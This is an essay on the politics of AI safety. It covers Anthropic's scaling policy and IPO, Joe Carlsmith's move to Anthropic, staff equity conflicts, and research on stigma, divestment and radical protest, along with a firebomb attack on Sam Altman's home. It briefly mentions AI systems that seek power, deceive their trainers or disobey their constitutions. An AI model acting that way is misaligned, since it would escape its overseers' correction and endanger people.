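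Written policies leave clearer evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against people using it to make biological or chemical weapons, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level at which the policy required them. The policy changed how Anthropic released the model, although it did not prevent the release.

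But a company can rewrite its own policy. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* He had once joined OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy to help oversee OpenAI's safety work, and few people have better credentials in the safety community. Putting a committed insider in charge of a policy therefore does not guarantee a stricter one. Anthropic may not have changed his views, though, because he may have thought all along that a company should not pause alone if pausing would achieve nothing.

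He had said something similar in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Asked at what level of capability he would halt development, he said, speaking only for himself, that no particular level would decide it. If he saw concrete signs that a very powerful AI wanted to do harm, he would not want to be involved. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and continue the race.

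Not every altered release counts as a success for safety. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei wanted to hold models back as part of a plan to build them as fast as possible.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith knew most of these objections when he went to Anthropic in November 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019, where he led a team that investigated how much good or harm advanced AI might do, and wrote reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their trainers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he would help design the "constitution" for Anthropic's model Claude, a document that describes the character and behaviour Claude should have.

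He began with the argument against his own job that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, since an instruction not to take over the world is easy to write but hard to make a system follow. He gave the argument some weight but thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing firsthand what he had been writing about.

The biggest objection was that Anthropic might do more harm than good by speeding up the AI race and eventually building something that destroys humanity. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good on balance, because a frontier lab is better placed than outsiders to test methods on the newest models, share evidence of danger and show other companies how to behave. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business. But he did not think Anthropic's overall effect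 settled the matter, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution, and he believed that Hubinger and others were doing good at Anthropic.

Some people think the priority should be to restrain the labs, which is easier from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but replied that somebody must also use the time it gains to learn how to make the systems safe. He accepted another drawback without argument, which was that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the safety community's talent.

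He had also negotiated his freedom to write. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said that if he could not do the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

To keep his move from looking like an endorsement, he also described his concerns about Anthropic. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In a wiser world, he argued, no company would be allowed to try with present knowledge, and the only good excuse for trying was that someone else would do it anyway. He thought Anthropic might at some point need to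 drop out of the race by itself, and wished he were more confident that it would.

Bagiński and Buteau had asked for almost this kind of statement. It removes much of the cover that a silent recruit would provide, at least among people who read it. But many more people will hear that Anthropic has hired a well-known critic of reckless AI development than will read several thousand words on his reservations. One commenter noted that many Anthropic employees seemed to agree with Carlsmith, yet their opinions didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. By November 2026 Amodei was asking Congress for binding limits on the labs. This moved the company towards its worried staff, but the reasons he gave were the speed of progress and the Hugging Face incident.

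Carlsmith has so far not found a reason to leave. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the research group Forethought's site, describes him as working on Claude's constitution and writing independently.

### Whether safety staff should own shares

Many of his readers first asked about money. One asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his job might require him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe, which could lose him a great deal of money. The reader thought honourable people are vulnerable to rationalising when the evidence is ambiguous, and that it usually would be.

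Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would go far toward removing it. He accepted them for now, partly to give money away and partly for security, freedom and his family. He planned to keep thinking about it and to give them up if he decided he should, for example because his role had changed. He also asked what rule would be best for everybody. If safety staff alone took a large pay cut to avoid the conflict, strong researchers with some interest in safety might choose capabilities jobs instead. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid that problem, but the company would have to agree.

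An Anthropic employee who holds equity said it hardly affected their decisions and that they had more reason to fear other pressures, such as a stable, high-status job, the company of colleagues and the pleasure of having inside information. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both can be right. A company could avoid the influence of equity by paying its safety staff in cash, but it can't easily keep them from being influenced by colleagues they like.

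People with shares could also be more persuasive in arguments inside a lab. One reader imagined a safety researcher telling colleagues that a delay would cost everyone money, including the speaker. This reader thought the same point would fail with the public, who often assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

Giving the shares away doesn't solve the problem either. According to an Anthropic employee, relatively early staff could pledge up to half their equity to charity and the company would add three times as much, while later staff could pledge up to a quarter and the company would match it one to one. Suppose an early employee pledges half of $10 million in shares. Charities can then expect $20 million, and the employee keeps $5 million. If a cautious decision cuts the share price by 10%, the employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. An employee who cares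 about those charities has more reason to protect the price than before the pledge.

### The money after the listing

That calculation stopped being hypothetical on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting staff options and similar rights. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that ordinary staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the co-founders up to a year. During that time, employees who might want to raise an alarm have most of their wealth in shares they can't sell.

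This means money could influence them, but not that it has. Around the time of the listing, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed the worries about internal models that Axios reported. And Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, though perhaps partly for other reasons, so caution may conflict with wealth less than critics assume.

The listing also gave Amodei some protection against investors. The Tech Portal reports that the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders can't outvote them, and that a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting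 rules make that promise easier to keep. But public shareholders can't force him to keep it, though the trust's directors, who are a majority of the board, could try.

Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out that they can change their minds and that the value of all this giving depends on the share price. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate that the fund is worth about $80 billion, the staff pledges about $23 billion and the company's matching shares about $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money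 pledged by staff would go to effective altruist groups and AI safety research.

Lab employees could become some of the most important funders of the organisations that judge their employers. The new version of Anthropic's policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Karnofsky had acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees were socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

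Organisations differ on taking money from the labs and their staff. METR, whose evaluators test frontier models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to be, and appear, impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks the field's progress, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees. The lack of a policy is not evidence of bias, since MIRI judges the labs harshly without one. But outsiders can check METR's independence against a rule, which they can't do for the others.

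Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, of not funding her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The funder's ties to Anthropic are well documented. Karnofsky co-founded it and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he left to study AI risk as a visiting scholar before he joined Anthropic. Carlsmith went directly from the funder to Anthropic. But a funder may turn down PauseAI because it thinks the group's strategy is wrong, and nobody has produced a grant decision that Coefficient Giving's staff made to please Anthropic. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

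People who share a belief can also direct money the same way without being asked. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Anthropic's employees have diverse views, that some may support groups close to PauseAI, and that drug company employees often donate to critics of their industry. It argues that shared friends, information, advisers and financial interests will still produce enough agreement to shape which work gets funded. It also notes that governments' increased spending on AI safety is a counterweight.

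The claim can't be tested yet because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. After that, nonprofits' accounts will show how much of the money went to groups that want to stop Anthropic and how much went to groups that advise it.

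## What stigma does to a profession

Stigma comes from outside the labs, unlike pressure from colleagues, managers and money, and it attaches to everyone in a profession, whatever their job. Supporters of stigma predict that it makes a field more expensive to staff, because some people refuse the work, and easier to regulate, because politicians lose little by restricting an industry that voters dislike. Opponents predict that people with scruples will leave first, that those who stay will stop listening, and that potential allies will think the campaigners are worse than the industry.

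Both predictions could come true. If some workers refuse a job on moral grounds, the employer has to pay more to fill it and also ends up with fewer employees who have moral objections. The size of each effect therefore matters more than whether it exists. Most of the evidence comes from industries much larger than frontier AI, which employs a few thousand highly paid researchers.

### Pay and scruples

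Adam Smith thought that opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their work, and he expected their pay to fall if that opinion ever changed. Schneider, Brun and Weber tested the idea in Switzerland in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024). They compared 177 students' ratings of how moral or immoral 20 industries were with wages in 32,638 survey responses from 2010 to 2016. An industry that students rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15% more an hour, after adjusting for factors such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties. The economists had chosen those industries themselves, so they asked research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose to draw up a list of 50. With that list, the premium was 7% based on students' ratings and 9% based on those of a broader sample of 303 people.

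Industries differ in many ways besides their reputations, so the economists also ran experiments. In the first, 240 students competed in groups of six for jobs as advisers. The job in some groups was to give a stranger honest advice, and in others to give false advice that would probably cost the stranger money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. Beforehand, a dice game had shown which students would lie for money at other people's expense. The liars offered to do the dishonest job in 91% of rounds and the others in 62%, although everyone could see who was profiting from it. Wages for honest advice settled near 2.90 Swiss francs a round, and dishonest advice paid between 1.50 and 3 francs more.

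The second experiment is closer to the dispute about safety jobs at AI labs. The job was to send Americans a false statement about gun violence and to move donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Each group filled four of these jobs every round, because simulated workers took any that students refused. A student who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, so someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and reduced the harm. But the more scrupulous students offered to work in 79% of rounds, compared with 97% for the others. One of the 354 participants left and gave up the money, knowing this would not change the donations.

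This supports Scott Alexander's worry that shaming the labs would mostly deter the people he wants inside them. It also weakens a common argument for taking a lab job, that somebody worse will do it otherwise. The argument may be correct, but many scrupulous people evidently don't act on it when the job seems unethical. Their absence matters because scrupulous students who got a job, harmful or beneficial, chose the more generous option 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the other students who got one.

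The experiment gave less support to the idea that those who stay become hardened. Students in the harmful job paid to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while students in a matching job that helped the gun safety charity paid to increase the benefit 17% of the time. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggested that students in the harmful job could more easily afford to do good because of their higher wages, or that they were making amends, but the experiment was not designed to test these explanations.

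These were students playing for a few francs, and the Swiss wage data covered industries that much of the public dislikes. Disapproval from the AI safety community alone reaches far fewer people. An AI lab could also easily afford the premium. If stigma forced a lab to add 15% to the $1 million it paid each of 3,000 researchers, the extra cost would be $450 million a year, about 0.03% of the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth when it went public. Higher pay is unlikely to slow a company like that. Losing a few people it can't replace at any salary might, though some of them would probably be safety researchers.

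A reputation for caution can also save an employer money. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2020), cited by Schneider and colleagues, found that firms and sectors with better environmental ratings paid lower wages for the same occupation. If AI works the same way, a lab with a good reputation for safety can hire more cheaply than one without. That fits both Dario Amodei's claim that recruits can push companies towards good practices and Remmelt Ellen's complaint that safety staff help a company recruit. A company benefits from the reputation whether or not it has earned it, and tobacco companies have run image campaigns aimed partly at recruits.

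Schneider and colleagues offer only what they call anecdotal evidence that stigma hurts recruitment. Facebook reportedly struggled to hire top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, which like Facebook are still in business, have told their shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder.

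### What divestment campaigns achieved

Divestment campaigners ask universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in an industry. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), a study funded by the conservation charity WWF-UK, drew on earlier campaigns, such as those against tobacco and apartheid, to predict what the one against fossil fuels would do. It concluded that the sales themselves would probably have little effect. University endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion but held only 2–5% of it in oil and gas shares, and other investors would quickly buy whatever they sold. After three decades of campaigning against tobacco, only about 80 funds out of more than 1,000 had sold substantial holdings, and the tobacco companies' earnings had boomed.

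They thought stigma was a far greater threat. Bad publicity can scare away customers, suppliers and potential employees, and politicians prefer to deal with companies that have clean reputations. Motorola gave up its defence business because of bad press. They cited earlier research on the arms industry for the claim about employees but gave no figures, so their study is weak evidence that stigma makes hiring harder.

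The divestment study is better evidence about regulation. It reported that campaigners had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws in almost every campaign it reviewed. The United States, for example, passed an anti-apartheid act in 1986 and a law on divestment from Sudan in 2007. But the study's table of nine campaigns gives weaker support. It has no information on the indirect effects of the campaigns against gambling, nuclear power and biotechnology, and it lists most arms companies as having escaped disapproval. A law that follows a campaign may also have other causes. Smoking kills many people, so governments would have had reason to restrict it even if no university had sold its tobacco shares.

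Bergman and Foxon's later study, *Impacts of the fossil fuel divestment movement*, also found strong indirect effects. In their interviews, even critics of the movement acknowledged that it had changed public discussion. That is an achievement, but it is far from changing how much oil companies produce.

Ansar and colleagues also found that stigma turns a few companies in an industry into scapegoats, often those that fail to change rather than the largest. Companies that fight their critics attract more disapproval than those that engage with them. This is better news for careful AI labs than Alexander's prediction that shame would hurt them most. But the same study predicted worse consequences for companies that say one thing and do another. A lab that warns about extinction while training ever stronger models is more exposed to that charge than a lab that never claimed to be worried.

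Some supporters of stigma want it to fall only on people who build frontier systems. Ansar and colleagues' work suggests that this would be hard, because stigma attached to one small part of a large company can threaten its sales everywhere. Schneider and colleagues' survey participants likewise rated whole firms and industries. Most people who disapprove of OpenAI probably won't ask which team an employee works on.

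There is also a little evidence that stigma can harden people. Ansar and colleagues quote a pair of researchers who thought that sanctions and disinvestment had perhaps made white South Africans more determined to keep apartheid. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s, so if they were right, the determination didn't last. Ansar and colleagues also warned that the investors who buy divested shares may care less about the environment and put less pressure on the companies. People have a similar worry that when a careful researcher turns down a lab job, somebody less careful will take it.

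### Scientists who restrained their own field

Researchers have sometimes held back their own field. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into bacteria that live in the human gut. The scientist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

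In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The next year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, issued rules for the research it funded. The agency relaxed them over the following years when the feared accidents did not happen.

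The moratorium came about mainly through agreement, and the funder's rules then made it last. Leaders in the field asked for it, gave up experiments of their own, and called nobody evil. Colleagues would surely have disapproved of anyone who broke it, but they would have been objecting to the act, and the offender would have valued their opinion. Katja Grace's proposal to stigmatise risky actions is closer to this than Geoffrey Miller's proposal to stigmatise the whole industry.

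Frontier AI has one of the conditions that made this possible, since its leading researchers are few and many know each other. But Berg's colleagues mostly worked at universities, no company had billions of dollars at stake, and one public funder could enforce the rules. The scientists also asked to delay particular experiments and agreed on when to resume. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI had comparable standing in their field, but they asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible and did not stop any work themselves.

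Human cloning is a better case for stigma. When scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, the prospect of cloning a person horrified people almost everywhere. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for it and asked private researchers to hold off. Many countries passed laws against it. The United States never passed a federal ban, though several states banned it, and still nobody is known to have cloned a person there. Disapproval probably helped prevent it in the absence of a federal ban.

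But cloning people was easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so no responsible doctor would have tried it on a woman, and there was little demand. The people who pursued it publicly fitted the prediction about who stays in a stigmatised field. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced any proof. Those who ignored the taboo had little money or credibility, so their lack of scruples didn't matter much. In AI, the companies that care least about disapproval might also be among the richest.

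Disapproval can also make people hide their work. The Chinese scientist who went to prison for editing babies' genes had kept the project within a small circle until the first babies were born. An AI lab could hide its work even more easily, because a new model stays inside the lab until the company releases it.

### Whether radical protest hurts moderates

Open protest might also drive away allies. Anyone who asks for modest rules on AI risks being lumped in with people who block streets or shout at employees. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it helps or harms the rest of the movement.

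Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics were either moderate or radical. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. When the first group poured blood and entrails on meat delivery trucks, average support for it fell from 3.94 to 2.99, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. The second experiment, about climate groups, gave a similar result, with support for the moderates rising from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. Both gains for the moderates were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

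Participants seemed to find the moderates more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, whereas radical aims made no reliable difference to it. Radical aims did reduce support for the group that held them, and by more than radical tactics did. A group that wants to ban superintelligence can therefore expect some unpopularity even if its protests are peaceful.

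Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may have favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups minutes apart and could easily compare them. In politics, an industry can also spend money to convince the public that the moderates and the radicals are the same people. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, with 485 people, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in the second, with 455, it only lowered support for the radicals.

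Studies of real protests also tend to find that moderates gain or at least lose nothing. The sociologist Herbert Haines examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, and Waging Nonviolence (2022) presents his work as good evidence that radicals can help moderates. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate Friends of the Earth. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* describes both this survey and a study of protests at the Grand National horse race, where public attitudes towards animals worsened at first but had improved six months later.

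Protesters themselves usually become less popular. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK, in which disruptive tactics could alienate people from the activists. The researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider movement. However, Willer and Feinberg found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, in six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. *Do protests work*, a critical review, concluded that a leading summary of the protest research got its main claims right but overstated the strength of some of the evidence.

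So a few disruptive protesters probably won't ruin the reputation of everyone who wants AI regulation, and they might make a law with inspections and waiting periods look moderate. But these studies surveyed the general public, and none asked oil workers or meat packers whether the protests had changed how they felt about their jobs. Alexander worried about how AI researchers would react, and Neel Nanda about how lab managers would. Those groups are small and know the subject well, and they might react quite differently from people reading about an unfamiliar group.

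### The protest and the firebomb

One Saturday in March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Stop the AI Race. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke. Elmore's group wants an unconditional pause, but according to Transformer, such protests ask chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does. The protest was peaceful and too small to show what a mass movement would do. There is no sign that it changed Anthropic's policy or led anyone at the company to resign.

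The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house came the following month, before dawn on 10 April. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, found that the suspect's writings from months before the attack repeatedly gave warnings like those of the safety community. He reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years.

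The gravest objection to stigma is that it can make violence look like self-defence. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, rejecting "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", but a condemnation comes too late to stop an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack, distinguishes the force behind laws from the violence of individuals and argues that only law can do what campaigners want. That gives someone who shares his fear a reason to reject firebombs as useless, as well as wrong.

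The safety community already enforces some limits on its members' language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, a television veteran who campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

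Transformer answers the objection by pointing out that the climate movement has grown without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. It also argues that political organising may prevent violence, because it gives angry people something else to do. On this view, the danger comes from frightening people without offering them a movement to join.

Events after the attack give the reply some support. Strangers on Instagram and Reddit cheered, and Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thought their reasons had nothing to do with extinction. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over a shooting at the same house. Some of the anger at AI executives is anger at billionaires, and would exist even if the safety community had said nothing.

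But the first suspect had found an organisation with lawful things to do, and it didn't stop him, although posting in a chat room is a much weaker tie than marching with people every month. Climate activism is also only one precedent, and the American anti-abortion movement is another. It holds that abortion doctors are killing children. Most of its members are peaceful and condemn violence, but extremists murdered several abortion doctors between 1993 and 2009. A campaign that blames deaths on a few named people looks more like the anti-abortion movement than like a campaign against carbon emissions. This is a reason to direct stigma at companies and their projects rather than at individual employees.

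### Signs of stigma in AI hiring

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether disapproval makes AI researchers harder to hire, more expensive or more likely to resign. The known resignations are poor evidence that it does. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over what they had seen inside the company, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for similar reasons. None of them said that protesters or old friends had shamed him into leaving. Leike's move to Anthropic also fits the idea that a lab's bad reputation drives careful people to other labs but not out of the field.

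Some lab employees have said that they care about others' opinions, but mostly those of their peers. The Anthropic employee who favoured a long moratorium would probably quit if enough people at other labs agreed, whereas Nazi comparisons only made an OpenAI researcher less willing to talk. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a norm among a few thousand colleagues could matter more than disapproval from a much larger public. Such a norm would also be harder for outsiders to create.

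Better data would be hard to get, but labs know how many people turn down their offers and could ask why. Researchers could compare acceptance rates at OpenAI before and after the summer of 2026 with those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Pay alone would be weak evidence of stigma, because salaries also rise when labs compete for the same few people.

The public already disapproves of AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were, on balance, even worse than their views of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. If the divestment studies are a guide, that should make AI easier to regulate. But the public objects to AI for different reasons than the safety community does. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would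 win measures such as a moratorium on data centres and drop the issue of extinction altogether. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that safety advocates who stay away will have no say in what it does. Leicht may be right about the movement's motives, but a moratorium on data centres would slow the labs whatever people's reasons for supporting it.
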